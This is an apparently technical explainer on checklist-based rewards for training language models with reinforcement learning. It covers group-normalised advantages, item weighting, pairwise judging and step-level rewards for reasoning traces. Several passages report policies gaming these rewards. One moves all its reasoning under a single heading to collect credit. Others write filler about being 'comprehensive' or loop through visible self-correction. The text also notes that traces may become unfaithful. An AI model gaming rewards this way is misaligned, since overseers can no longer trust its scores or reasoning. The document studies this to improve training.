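| B (fails U2, T2) | 0.67 (−1.41) | 0.5 (−1.69) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.72) |
| C (fails U3) | 0.83 (0) | 0.9 (+0.39) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.9 (+0.49) |
| D (fails none) | 1 (+1.41) | 1 (+0.91) | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+0.74) |

An all-or-nothing reward pushes the policy away from A, which is a few words too long, as strongly as from B, which is wrong. It also needs a perfect response like D in the group, because otherwise every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that group. With a weak policy and a long checklist, this could happen in most groups.

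Making U2 a required item hardly changes B's advantage, since B was already the worst of the four. It affects the good responses more, because B's score of zero widens the spread of scores in the group. D's lead over A falls from 0.52 to 0.25, so training pushes the policy less toward fixing small faults. The requirement matters most when a false response would otherwise have done well. A response that failed only U2 would score 0.8 under the weighted mean, enough for a positive advantage in a weak group.

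### What happens when every response passes

All four responses pass U1, so U1 is saturated. Without it, the total weight is 8 and the rewards are 0.875, 0.375, 0.875 and 1. Each old reward R is related to the new reward R′ in the same way:

R = 0.2 + 0.8R′.

GRPO's normalisation removes any shift or rescaling of a whole group's rewards, so the 0.2 and the 0.8 disappear and the advantages are still 0.39, −1.69, 0.39 and 0.91. The same happens with any item that every response passes. If the item has a share α of the total weight, then R = α + (1 − α)R′, and normalisation removes both α and 1 − α. An item that every response fails also has no effect on the advantages, because then R = (1 − α)R′.

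The cancellation is exact only if nothing is added to the standard deviation, a condition that Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) state in their proof in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, but its effect is negligible unless the responses have almost identical rewards.

T3 is saturated too, so only four of the six items affect the comparison. Saturated items are common. Across three models and four datasets, Yazdani and colleagues found that all the responses in a group got the same verdict on between 52% and 81% of items.

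A universal item therefore provides a training signal only when some responses in the group fail it and others pass. When a fault is rare, this is much more likely in a large group. If 5% of responses drift off topic, at least one does so in 19% of groups of four, 56% of groups of 16 and 96% of groups of 64.

Saturated items can do harm when training adds another reward to the checklist score. Suppose A ends with a question for the child and D doesn't, and a separate reward gives 0.11 for such a question. With U1 on the list, A gets 1.01 and D gets 1.00. Without U1, A gets 0.985 and D still gets 1.00. Both responses pass U1, but including it reverses their ranking because it narrows the gap between their checklist scores from 0.125 to 0.10, while the other reward stays at 0.11. Standardising each reward within the group before adding them prevents this.

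Weng and colleagues subtract the group's mean but don't divide by its standard deviation. In setups like theirs, the factor of 0.8 doesn't cancel, so U1 shrinks every checklist difference by a fifth.

### Giving more weight to items that separate responses

If saturated items do nothing, their weight could go to the items that tell the responses apart. Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Work*, do this with DIVA, short for discriminative variance weighting, which sets the weights afresh for each prompt and group of responses. Yazdani and colleagues describe it as weighting each item's graded score by the variance of that score across the responses. In the simplest version of that idea,

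wₖ = Var(sₖ) / Σⱼ Var(sⱼ).

For a yes-or-no item with pass rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). It is 0 when the responses all pass or all fail, and highest, at 0.25, when half of them pass.

In the sky group, U1 and T3 get no weight. The other four items each have one failure in four responses, so they get a weight of 1/4 each. The rewards become 0.75 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.75 for C and 1 for D. The ranking is the same, but leaving out the central fact now lowers the reward by the same amount as exceeding the word limit, because variance doesn't measure importance.

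Cook and colleagues report that their approach raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 11.8%, outperforming holistic reward models and earlier checklist methods. In this benchmark, a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The gain reflects the whole approach, including the checklists, so the weighting may account for only part of it.

Similar schemes have had mixed results in tests. In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in many ways and averaged its scores on four open-ended benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO with fixed item weights reached 54.77. SAW, which adapts the weights to how much the rewards vary within a batch, reached 57.42, but POW3R, which rescales human weights by the contrast between responses, reached only 52.98.

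The main danger of weighting items by variance is that a rare but serious failure counts for little. Suppose that in a group of 16, one response suggests that the child look at the sun to see the effect. The item that forbids this has a pass rate of 15/16 and a variance of 0.059. Another item asks for an everyday comparison, which half of the responses include, so its variance is 0.25. If these were the only two items, their weights would be 0.19 and 0.81. The dangerous response would score 0.81 if it included a comparison, while a safe response without one would score 0.19. Multiplying the variances by hand-set importance weights helps, but the safety item would need more than four times the importance weight of the other for the two to count equally. It is simpler to make the safety item a requirement and keep it outside the variance weighting.

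Weighting items by variance also favors noisy ones. If an item is so vague that the judge's verdict is close to a coin toss, its pass rate is near one half, so it gets close to the maximum weight.

### Treating a verdict as evidence

Yazdani and colleagues take a different approach, borrowed from the theory behind standardised tests. They assume that each response has a single hidden quality z, and that it passes item k with probability

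P = Φ( aₖ(z − bₖ) ),

where bₖ is the item's difficulty, aₖ is how sharply the item separates good responses from bad ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. A small network predicts aₖ and bₖ from the text of the prompt and the item, and training keeps updating it. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts, given a bell-shaped prior expectation of z.

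This treats rare failures very differently. If a response of a given quality should pass an item with probability 0.9, failing it shifts the estimate of the response's quality nine times as much as passing it would. An item on which the judge guesses should end up with a low aₖ, because its verdicts don't correlate with those on the other items.

With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the method met 1.7 percentage points more of the checklist items than ordinary GRPO, averaged over four datasets. The researchers ran each training condition once and measured success only on the checklists themselves. The model of quality also lets the method judge only the most informative items. When it judged half of the items, it came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO that judged all of them. This may be the more useful result, since judging takes a lot of compute.

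The assumption of a single quality is strong because it requires every item to become easier to pass as responses get better overall. A 150-word limit may not fit this pattern, since a fuller explanation of scattering is more likely to exceed it. A response can also lose a lot for a surprising failure that may not be serious, such as not greeting the child by name when nearly every other response does.

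### Counting the same thing twice

Suppose the list gains an item T4, "It says that blue light bounces around the sky more than red light", with a weight of 3. T4 only rewords T2. The total weight rises to 13, and a response that leaves out scattering now loses 6/13 of its score, or 46%, instead of 30%.

Overlap is often less obvious than this. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 attempts on five criteria meant to be distinct. Pairwise correlations between the criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, averaging about 0.60, which suggests two or three underlying qualities instead of five. Correlated items aren't always redundant, though. A strong report tends to do well on everything, and in this benchmark each criterion still contributed to decisions on whether to accept the work.

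Correlation also limits one of the main attractions of a checklist, which is that the judge's errors on different items partly cancel. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, work out by how much. If the errors are independent and equally large, the weighted mean has the noise of a plain average over

M = (Σ wₖ)² / Σ wₖ²

items. For the sky list, M is 100/20, or 5, so unequal weights cost the equivalent of one item out of six. But a judge that believes the sky reflects the sea will get U2 and T2 wrong together, and Bhattarai and colleagues note that shared errors of this kind don't average away.

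One remedy is to choose weights that take the overlap into account. Shen and colleagues, whose recursive splitting multiplies items and so needs a check on repetition, look for the weights that make

(wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

as large as possible. Here μ lists how much each item favours the better response on average, and Σ holds the variances and covariances of the item scores. The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Take three items with equal variances and equal μ, two of which have a correlation of 0.9 while the third is unrelated to both. The twins get about 0.53 each for every 1 that the third item gets, so together they count roughly as one item.

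In practice Σ is unknown, and a rollout group of, say, eight responses is too small to estimate the covariances of twenty items reliably. Pooling data over many prompts gives more stable estimates, but this is difficult when each prompt has its own list.

*MatrixReward* still computes the overlap between items within each group, using three to five items and eight responses. An item's weight rises with the spread of its verdicts and falls with their correlation to those of the other items. A second step blends these weights with importance weights set in advance. Using the blend instead of the preset weights alone raised the average across four benchmarks from 60.24 to 63.02. One drawback is that the first step gives a high weight to an item with random verdicts, since they vary a lot and don't correlate with the other items.

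Double counting also occurs when training adds an overall score to a checklist, because the overall score reflects many of the same qualities. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) addresses this by subtracting the part of a general preference reward that a linear combination of the checklist items can explain, and rewarding only the remainder. The same kind of subtraction can separate a reward for reasoning from a reward for the answer.

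### Comparing responses item by item

A and C tie at 0.9 under the weighted mean. Both pass T2, so they get equal credit for explaining scattering, even if a child would follow only one of the explanations. Finer grades would help, but the judge would then have to apply the same scale to every response in separate calls. Jia, Yang and colleagues argue in *Open Rubric System* (2026) that this need for absolute calibration limits how well any sum of separately judged items can distinguish open-ended responses. In their alternative, OpenRS, the judge compares two responses side by side and decides which is better on each item.

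The judge first lists the meaningful differences between the responses and writes weighted items about them, following a fixed set of principles. It then gives each item a verdict vₖ from −2 (the first response is clearly worse) to 2 (clearly better), and a formula outside the judge combines them:

S = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ.

On the sky items, A might beat C by one point on U3, lose by one point on T1, and win by one point on T2 because its explanation is clearer. If A and C score the same on the other items, S is (1 − 1 + 3) / 10, or 0.3, which breaks the tie between them.

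During training, Jia and colleagues pick one response at random from each group and compare the others with it, rather than comparing every pair, so the number of comparisons grows linearly with the size of the group. Requirements that a program can check are scored separately, and each adds or subtracts a fixed amount depending on whether the response meets it.

On four benchmarks of preference judgement, OpenRS, which compares responses with each other, averaged 89.4, against 86.1 for a version that scored them separately. The researchers then trained the same policy with each of three rewards. Its average score on five benchmarks was 71.3 with OpenRS's comparisons, 69.4 with separate scores and 68.4 with a conventional reward model. Most of the lead over separate scoring came from two benchmarks, and on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, the policy trained with comparisons scored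 slightly below the other two.

On RewardBench v2, the advantage of comparing two responses over scoring them separately seems to come mainly from writing the checklist items after seeing how the responses differ. When the items came from the prompt alone, accuracy fell from 90.7 to 86.2, practically the same as the 86.1 for separate scoring.

*MatrixReward* gives a cleaner test because it keeps the checklist fixed. The judge compares every pair of responses on every item, and each response's share of wins replaces its verdict. With the same rule for turning results into a reward, win rates led to an average benchmark score of 63.02, compared with 57.86 for scoring each response separately. But AlpacaEval 2.0, which also compares pairs of responses, accounts for 13 of the roughly 21 points gained across all the benchmarks, and the model that judged the training responses also scored the benchmarks.

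Comparing pairs doesn't remove the problem of compensation. The OpenRS formula is still a weighted mean, so a response can lose badly on truth and win on charm. Shen, Liu and colleagues use a different rule, which measures how far a response's win rates are from the best and the worst in its group:

R = D₋ / (D₊ + D₋),

where D₊ is the distance from an imaginary response that matches the group's best result on every item, and D₋ is the distance from one that matches the worst. Say there are two equally weighted items, on which the best result is 1 and the worst 0. A response with 0.7 on both gets 0.70, and one with 1 and 0.4 gets 0.64, although a plain average treats them alike. Among poor responses the preference is reversed, and 0.6 and 0 beats 0.3 and 0.3. Replacing this rule with a weighted average of win rates lowered the benchmark average to 59.83.

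Weng and colleagues argue for keeping separate scores. A list written before any responses exist applies the same standard to all of them and can be reused throughout training. In OpenRS, each comparison with the reference response has its own items, so A and C may get different scores simply because the judge used different items for each.

The other objection to comparing pairs is that it takes more judge calls. For eight responses and five items, separate scoring takes 40 calls, while comparing every pair on every item takes 140, or 280 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the response shown first. Asking about all five items in one call per pair reduces the 140 calls to 28. In the *MatrixReward* experiments, that version averaged 62.23, less than a point below the full procedure.

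## Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Nearly all the verdicts so far concern the final response. Many models now write a reasoning trace before they answer, and a judge can use a checklist to grade the trace too. This takes extra judge calls, so it is only worthwhile if the trace contains information about quality that the answer doesn't.

### The same answer by different reasoning

*AutoRubric*, by Jia, Zhang and colleagues, describes a method for training models on questions with images. (Rao and Callison-Burch's grading software of the same name is a separate project.) In one example from the paper, the task is to find how many equal rhombuses make up a folding door. Each rhombus has sides 0.4 units long and a 60° angle, and the open door is 8 units wide. A rhombus with that angle is as wide as its side is long, so there are 8/0.4, or 20, rhombuses. One reasoning trace follows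 this argument. Another divides 8 by 0.4, halves the result to get 10, adds 1 to get 11, and then switches to 20 with no real explanation.

Grading against an answer key gives both traces a reward of 1. GRPO applies a single advantage to every part of a response, so rewarding the second trace makes the halving and the extra 1 more likely, along with the correct answer. With the next door, the model may stop at 11.

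Solutions with the right answer often contain wrong steps. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had a model judge each step in 1,000 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of these solutions had at least one wrong step. In solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right. The exact figures depend on the judge, but human annotators have found a similar pattern. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite a human-annotated benchmark in which 51.8% of the correct answers to olympiad-level problems came with invalid reasoning.

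*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that flawed steps matter most when someone uses the trace, for example to debug a program or teach a pupil. They also matter when an agent acts on an intermediate result.

### Right and wrong steps

In mathematics, the obvious way to check reasoning is to mark each step as correct or incorrect. Process reward models do this, usually after training on steps that people have labelled. A program can sometimes check the steps better, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends mechanical checks wherever possible, such as recomputing the arithmetic, running a proof checker or replaying an agent's tool calls.

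This works less well for the sky prompt. A trace might include "Rayleigh's name is probably too much for a ten-year-old" and "a pinball machine might be a good comparison". Neither thought is correct or incorrect in the way that 8/0.4 = 20 is. A trace could also contain only true statements and still ignore the child's age. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* that for open-ended requests the judge should assess whether the trace as a whole deals with the user's intent, the constraints and the trade-offs.

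Marking steps separately also works poorly for long traces in which the model explores and backtracks. Lee and Hockenmaier note that a wrong step gets low marks even if the model corrects it a line later.

### General criteria and checkpoints

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the many published criteria for traces into four groups. They call the first group "groundedness", while others call it factuality. The examples below are for the question "Pens cost £2 for a pack of three. How much do 12 pens cost?"

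| Criterion | What it requires of a step | A step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | It agrees with the question and any evidence supplied | "A pack of two costs £3" |
| Validity | It follows from earlier steps without error | "Four packs at £2 each cost £6" |
| Coherence | Earlier steps have supplied what it needs | "Now multiply by 4", when no 4 has appeared |
| Utility | It helps to reach the right answer | "Pens usually come in blue or black" |

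A trace can do well on one criterion and badly on another. The remark about colours is true but useless. "Now multiply by 4" is valid, since anyone can work out where the 4 comes from, but it isn't coherent, because the reader has to fill in the missing step. Coherence is the most subjective of the four criteria, because people disagree about which steps are too obvious to write down.

A model that judges one criterion well may not judge another well. In results that Lee and Hockenmaier collected, models that were good at detecting ungrounded steps were not reliably good at detecting invalid ones. Process reward models trained to predict whether a step leads to the right answer were also significantly worse at finding errors than models trained on labelled errors. A single mark for "reasoning quality" is therefore a poor substitute for separate marks. The judging instructions in *Filtered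 Reasoning Score* (2026) require separate marks from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality.

All four criteria are universal items. A checkpoint, by contrast, names a particular step in solving one problem. One problem used by Xie, Zhao and colleagues states that x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and asks for xy + 1/(xy). Its checklist includes these three checkpoints:

- The solution multiplies the two equations to get 12.
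- It expands the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy).
- It subtracts 2 to get 10.

The second checkpoint gives the correct expansion, which the judge would otherwise have to work out to assess validity. But the checkpoints describe only one way to solve the problem, whereas a validity criterion applies to any method.

### Thinking Checklist Reward

Open-ended requests have no worked solution from which to take checkpoints, so Liu and colleagues' method, Thinking Checklist Reward, uses preference pairs instead. GPT-4o receives a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and infers which considerations are present in the preferred answer but missing from the rejected one. It writes them as short noun phrases, such as "assumption validation", rather than instructions, such as "list three examples". The 13,827 training prompts have about five checklist items each.

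GPT-4o receives only the two answers, not any reasoning that led to them, so the checklist items are guesses about what a good writer would have considered.

During training, the policy writes a trace and an answer, which receive separate scores:

1. A judge model rates the trace on each item as very poor (2), poor (4), adequate (6), good (8) or excellent (10).
2. The average becomes r_chk = max((mean − 6)/4, 0). An adequate trace gets 0 and an excellent one gets 1. A trace below adequate also gets 0, so a harsh verdict can't push the reward below that of a merely adequate trace.
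3. A conventional reward model scores the final answer, and the researchers rescale its output to a number r_out between 0 and 1.
4. A running average, α, tracks the usual ratio of r_chk to r_out. Each new response changes it slightly: α ← 0.99α + 0.01(r_chk/r_out).
5. The surplus is max(r_chk − α·r_out, 0). It measures how much better the trace is than one would expect from the answer.
6. The surplus is multiplied by 0.05 and added to the rest of the reward, which is 0.9·r_out plus 0.1 if the output has the right format.

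Suppose a trace averages 8, the answer scores 0.6 and α is 0.5. Then r_chk is 0.5. The answer's score predicts 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of that, so the surplus is 0.2 and the bonus is 0.01.

The subtraction is meant to avoid double counting. When GPT-4o scored both parts of responses from Qwen3 models, the trace and answer scores were correlated at 0.46 to 0.50. A better answer needs a higher-scoring trace to earn the same bonus, but the total reward still rises. An extra 0.1 in r_out adds 0.09 to the reward and, because the researchers cap the ratio in step 4 at 5, reduces the bonus by at most 0.025.

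A bonus of 0.01 is tiny, about one point on the reward model's original scale of −25 to 70. It matters when the answers in a rollout group score almost the same, because normalising advantages within the group magnifies the remaining differences, along with the judge's random errors. The traces can then determine which responses the update favours.

### How much the thinking checklist helped

Liu and colleagues trained five models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, both with and without the thinking checklist. GPT-4.1 then compared the two versions' answers. The main figure is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, averaged over three test sets.

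| Model | Gain over the same training without the checklist | 95% interval, prompts pooled | Gain over the checklist without subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.58 | 0.21 to 16.04 | 8.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.92 | 1.88 to 17.54 | 2.83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.25 | 0.62 to 16.67 | 8.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.67 | −0.63 to 15.00 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 7.75 | −1.46 to 14.61 | 5.33 |

The test sets have only 80, 200 and 200 prompts, so the intervals are wide and two of them include zero. All five gains are positive, which is encouraging, but they are not five independent confirmations because the models shared the same prompts and judge. The evidence for subtraction is weaker, with gains of only 1.67 and 2.83 points on two of the models.

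Models also did all the grading. One wrote the items, others scored the traces and answers during training, and GPT-4.1 decided which model won. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the models trained with the checklist to be better, but Liu and colleagues used it only on the 80-prompt set. Longer answers don't seem to explain the result, because answers stayed about the same length in the run the researchers examined, while the traces grew longer.

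Liu and colleagues ran the most relevant comparison for universal reasoning steps only on Qwen2.5-7B. They replaced the prompt-specific checklists with one seven-item list for every prompt, covering understanding the user's intent, identifying constraints, making a plan, using relevant information, avoiding unsupported assumptions, considering trade-offs, and reasoning consistently. They also tried giving the reasoning trace a single overall score. The prompt-specific checklists did better than both alternatives on all three test sets.

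This result favours task-specific items, but one model is weak evidence, and the comparison has a confound. The prompt-specific lists came from pairs in which someone had already chosen the better answer, so they gave the judge information about that choice, which it lacked when using the shared list or giving an overall mark. A fairer test would derive the shared list from the same pairs, as Auto-Rubric does for final answers.

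The prompt-specific items still have a lot in common. Liu and colleagues sorted a random sample of 5,000 into ten kinds of thinking behaviour:

| Behaviour | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Relating the reasoning to the particular context | 18.5% |
| Adapting to the user | 17.2% |
| Planning what to cover | 15.9% |
| Planning a logical argument | 10.4% |
| Planning the organisation of the answer | 8.4% |
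| Weighing trade-offs | 7.9% |
| Checking evidence and facts | 7.3% |
| Working out the user's intent | 5.7% |
| Considering risks and safety | 4.5% |
| Keeping track of constraints | 4.1% |

The checklist items describe the same ten behaviours repeatedly, but almost always in different words. Only 105 of about 70,000 items were duplicates. Intent and constraints rank near the bottom, though most people would put them near the top of a list of universal steps. Their low rank doesn't mean they are unimportant, because GPT-4o was looking for what the weaker answer had missed, and a constraint that both answers met would rarely produce an item.

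Some items are also more about content than thinking. "Historical context (timelines of adoption, obsolescence, and replacement)" could just as well be an item for the final answer. In one example, about the problems facing education, the trace from the model trained with the checklist has a four-step plan that ends with ensuring that the answer is comprehensive. Its answer does cover more than that of the model trained without the checklist. But a model can easily write that an answer should be comprehensive, and rewarding such sentences will lead it to write more of them.

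### A separate reward for each step

Thinking Checklist Reward gives the whole reasoning trace one score. In mathematics, where steps are easier to separate, Xie, Zhao and colleagues assign each verdict to the step it concerns.

To write the checklists, GPT-5 first solves each problem several times. Its attempts are checked against the known answer and sorted into correct and flawed ones, and GPT-5 then writes items based on the differences between them. Some items describe standard steps, some describe common errors, and some give credit for an unusually elegant approach. In the problem with x and y, the error is leaving out the 2 when expanding the product, and the elegant approach is finding the answer without solving for x or y.

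The policy writes its solution under numbered headings. For each checklist item, the judge decides whether it applies and which step it belongs to. Items for standard steps share a total of 0.8, those for errors share −1 and those for elegant approaches share 1, split equally within each type. The method adds up the credit for each step and normalises it across the rollout group, comparing step 2 in one response with step 2 in the others. It adds the result, only for the text of that step, to the usual advantage for a correct answer, which applies to the whole response.

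Suppose a response has an advantage of +1 for its answer but makes a known error in step 2 and gets −1.4 for that step. The total for the text of step 2 is −0.4, so training makes that text less likely. The rest of the solution keeps its +1, adjusted for any verdicts on the other steps. Awkwardly, the method compares step 2 across solutions even though two good solutions may do different things there.

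These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| DAPO, answer only | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| Checklist, one score per response | 68.96 | 73.06 |
| Checklist, a score for each step | 72.53 | 75.81 |

The last two rows use the same items and the same judge, so comparing them largely isolates the effect of where the reward is assigned. For the smaller model, a checklist with one score per response added 1.70 points to DAPO, and assigning the verdicts to steps added another 3.57, which was most of the gain. The improvement was largest on benchmarks with longer solutions. Scoring each step also beat scoring the whole response on all four programming benchmarks, but by only 0.2 to 1.5 points.

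Without normalisation across responses, the 8B model's average fell to 56.76. Saturated items, which every response passed, now added to the reward each time, whereas normalisation would have cancelled them out. In response, the policy put all its reasoning under a single heading, so one step received all the credit.

Two of the researchers checked the judge on 664 items. They agreed with 89.3% of its verdicts on whether an item applied and 80.7% of its choices of step. This level of agreement seems good enough, since even a much weaker judge, Qwen3-4B, produced an average of 71.00.

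On the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 competition, the share of solutions with a correct answer and no wrong steps was 34.5% with one score per response and 46.7% with a score for each step, or about 10 solutions compared with 14.

In a larger sample, 48.1% of responses from the model trained with one score per response were stuck in loops of repetition and self-correction, compared with 26.5% from the model trained with a score for each step. Xie, Zhao and colleagues attribute the loops to a checklist that rewards visible effort. That can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model looped in 56.8% of its responses by the same measure. But the untrained model used hardly any self-correcting phrases, while the model trained with one score per response averaged 25 per solution.

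### Checkpoints from a model's own solutions

Step-wise rewards needed GPT-5 to write the checklists. Jia, Zhang and colleagues don't need a stronger model for the solutions, because they use ones written by a lightly trained version of the model itself. This version attempts each problem eight times. If more than three attempts reach the right answer, another model reads the correct attempts and lists the steps they have in common. They reason that a step found in most correct solutions is probably necessary, while one found in a single solution may be a mistake or a detour. About two-thirds of the problems yielded a checklist, with 3.5 checkpoints on average.

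The reward combines the correctness of the answer with the share of checkpoints the trace passes. The researchers compared training on this reward with training on the answer alone, and with a version in which a judge scored the trace without checkpoints. They report ordinary accuracy and a stricter measure that counts a right answer only if it matches the reasoning's conclusion.

| Reward | Ordinary accuracy | Strict accuracy | Difference |
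|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.75 | 47.06 | 6.69 |
| Answer and a score for the trace, no checkpoints | 53.11 | 49.43 | 3.68 |
| Answer and checkpoints | 55.26 | 53.24 | 2.02 |

Grading the trace without checkpoints made the reasoning more consistent with the answers, but ordinary accuracy fell slightly. Adding checkpoints improved both consistency and accuracy. This is some of the better evidence for decomposition, but as before, the comparison is complicated because the checkpoints contain information from correct solutions that the other judge didn't have. The judge also reads only text, so without checkpoints it presumably had to grade reasoning about a diagram it couldn't see.

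Strict accuracy may also let muddled reasoning through. The muddled solution to the folding-door problem might well pass, because its reasoning ends with 20 and its answer is 20.

### Valid solutions that the checklist doesn't expect

A list of required steps can penalise a sound solution that takes another route. For example, the problem with x and y can also be solved by substituting for y, which gives 4x² − 12x + 3 = 0. Depending on the root, xy is 5 + 2√6 or 5 − 2√6. These numbers are reciprocals, so xy + 1/(xy) is 10 either way. This solution is longer but valid, and it contains none of the three checkpoints.

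Checkpoints based on common steps have the same weakness. If most of a model's correct solutions multiply the equations, the quadratic solution loses credit for being unusual. Training then reinforces the method the model already used most. Xie, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their lists may favour the methods GPT-5 tends to use. They sample several solutions per problem to reduce this bias, and a correct answer keeps a separate advantage. Thinking Checklist Reward limits the damage because an unusual trace can lose at most a 0.05 bonus.

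*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RGR-GRPO, a method that divides a checklist into factual criteria, which check intermediate and final results, and process criteria, which check for essential steps and sound logic. OpenAI's o3 writes both kinds from a reference solution whose final answer is correct. The reward is normally the weighted mean of all the verdicts, but a response that meets every factual criterion gets the full reward of 1, even if it fails some or all of the process criteria.

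Suppose the list for the same problem has two factual items, "the product of the equations is 12" (weight 2) and "the answer is 10" (weight 5), and one process item, "multiplies the equations instead of solving for x and y" (weight 3). A solution that gets both results by a method the judge doesn't recognise scores 0.7 under the weighted mean, and the rule raises this to 1. But the quadratic solution never produces the 12, so it fails a factual item and scores 0.5. The rule protects unusual solutions only if the factual items are limited to results that every valid solution must contain.

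It also loses some of the process criteria's ability to catch faulty reasoning. Two solutions with all the right results both score 1, even if one has faulty logic. A factual item on an intermediate result might still catch the error. For example, the folding-door checklist would do so if it had an item on the number of rhombuses before the final correction.

In practice, the process criteria made little difference. Bi and colleagues averaged the scores of Qwen2.5-7B on 12 benchmarks after different kinds of training:

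| Reward | Average |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 52.3 |
| One overall mark, by comparison with a reference answer | 52.7 |
| Factual criteria only | 53.5 |
| Factual and process criteria | 53.7 |
| Full RGR-GRPO, factual criteria only | 55.2 |
| Full RGR-GRPO, factual and process criteria | 55.8 |

Adding the process criteria gained 0.2 points in one comparison and 0.6 in the other. Small gains would be expected, since these criteria don't count under the rule when the facts are right.

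The full method adds a rewriting step to the reward. When no response in a group is perfect, the policy receives its best one along with the criteria that response failed, and writes an improved version that joins the group. With the complete checklist, this step added 2.1 points, while using that checklist instead of an overall mark as the reward added 1.0. At least in this experiment, the checklist items were more useful as advice for rewriting than for calculating the reward.

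### Listing errors instead of steps

A checklist can also describe only known mistakes, so that a solution can take any route that avoids them. The step-wise experiments suggest that this can work. With only the error items, Xie, Zhao and colleagues reached 71.97, not far below the 72.53 they reached with the full list.

Sanders, Weir and colleagues build much larger lists in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026). A model reads reasoning traces that led to wrong answers, along with the right answers where available, and describes what went wrong. In their first experiment, this produced a list of about 250 errors for each field. Each error has a short description, a keyword and details of how to recognise it. The judge first picks the keywords relevant to a new trace, then checks only the errors filed under them and fails the trace if any one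 applies.

Before any of this, a model condenses the trace to the steps that influenced the final answer. Otherwise the judge would penalise ideas that the policy tried and rightly abandoned.

The lists helped a judge catch more bad traces in programming, mathematics and chemical engineering, but the judge also rejected more good ones. This is hard to avoid when a single error fails a trace, because one false alarm is then enough to reject a good trace, as under the all-or-nothing rule.

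The researchers then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using a list of errors built from 200 traces known to be wrong. The model's accuracy was 5.5% before reinforcement learning. Training raised it to 10.5% with a judge that had no list, 15.2% with a judge that had the error list, and 16.1% with an answer key. The error list came impressively close to the answer key, given that it needed less than a fifth as many known answers. These are the best scores during training, on 340 problems, so the gap between the error list and the answer key is about three problems. On programming tasks, the model trained with the list solved two of 80 problems (2.5%), and the model trained without it solved none.

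The error list worked best with a penalty for very short traces. Without one, the easiest way to avoid a listed error is to write less. A list of required steps has the opposite weakness, since it encourages the policy to write more. An error list also can't catch a mistake that nobody has seen before, so it needs updating as the policy changes.

### What the trace leaves out

Every method here assumes that the trace is worth reading. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish two common meanings of "faithfulness". The first is that the trace agrees with the question and with its own earlier steps, which a judge can check. The second is that it accurately represents how the model reached its answer, which no checklist item about the text can establish. Rewarding visible reasoning may make it less faithful in the second sense.

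Some errors leave no sign in the trace even when the model is hiding nothing. *ADAPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to sort voice recordings into 12 commands. A wrong file path made every recording load as silence, so the agent labelled all 158,538 of them "unknown". Its log showed no error, so a judge that read only the log would have had no reason to object.

Their system uses a checklist too, but the judge can also open the agent's files and run code. In this case the judge found identical probabilities for every recording, traced them to the bad path and gave the agent instructions for fixing it. The checklist guides the agent while it works and isn't a training reward. On 38 of the easier data-science competitions, with five attempts at each, this supervision raised the agent's best result by an average of 8.2 percentile points over the same setup without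 it.

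## Testing whether a checklist trains a better model

A checklist can make a judge more accurate without improving the model trained on its scores, or improve the model without making the judge more accurate. To test whether a checklist trains a better model, researchers have to train the same model several times and change only the grading. The prompts, starting policy, judge, number of judge calls and training method all have to stay the same. If the checklist run also uses a stronger judge, or a checklist based on a reference answer that the judge in the comparison run wasn't given, the result no longer shows the effect of the checklist alone.

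What a test shows also depends on what the checklist is compared with. A comparison with a holistic score from the same judge directly tests whether splitting the grade into separate items helps. To test whether each prompt needs its own items, the comparison should be with a list shared across prompts. A comparison with a reward model tests written criteria against learned preferences, but it also changes the model that does the grading. Some results, such as DIVA's gain over holistic reward models, can't be attributed to the checklist alone.

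The choice of benchmark can also favour the checklist-trained model. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench count how many of a prompt's constraints a response meets, which is close to what a task-specific checklist rewards during training. A gain on these benchmarks is worth having because people want models to follow instructions, but it is weak evidence that the model's explanations have become clearer or its claims more accurate.

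### RLCF and its alternatives

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares RLCF with an unusually wide range of alternatives. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses to each prompt from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A grading method picks the better response, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs.

Two of the alternatives use reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Another has the 72-billion-parameter judge rate every response from 1 to 5 on four fixed qualities (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty) and averages the ratings. The closest comparison to RLCF uses the same judge, nearly the same instructions and the same 25 samples, but no checklist. The researchers also trained the policy to imitate the 72-billion-parameter model's responses directly.

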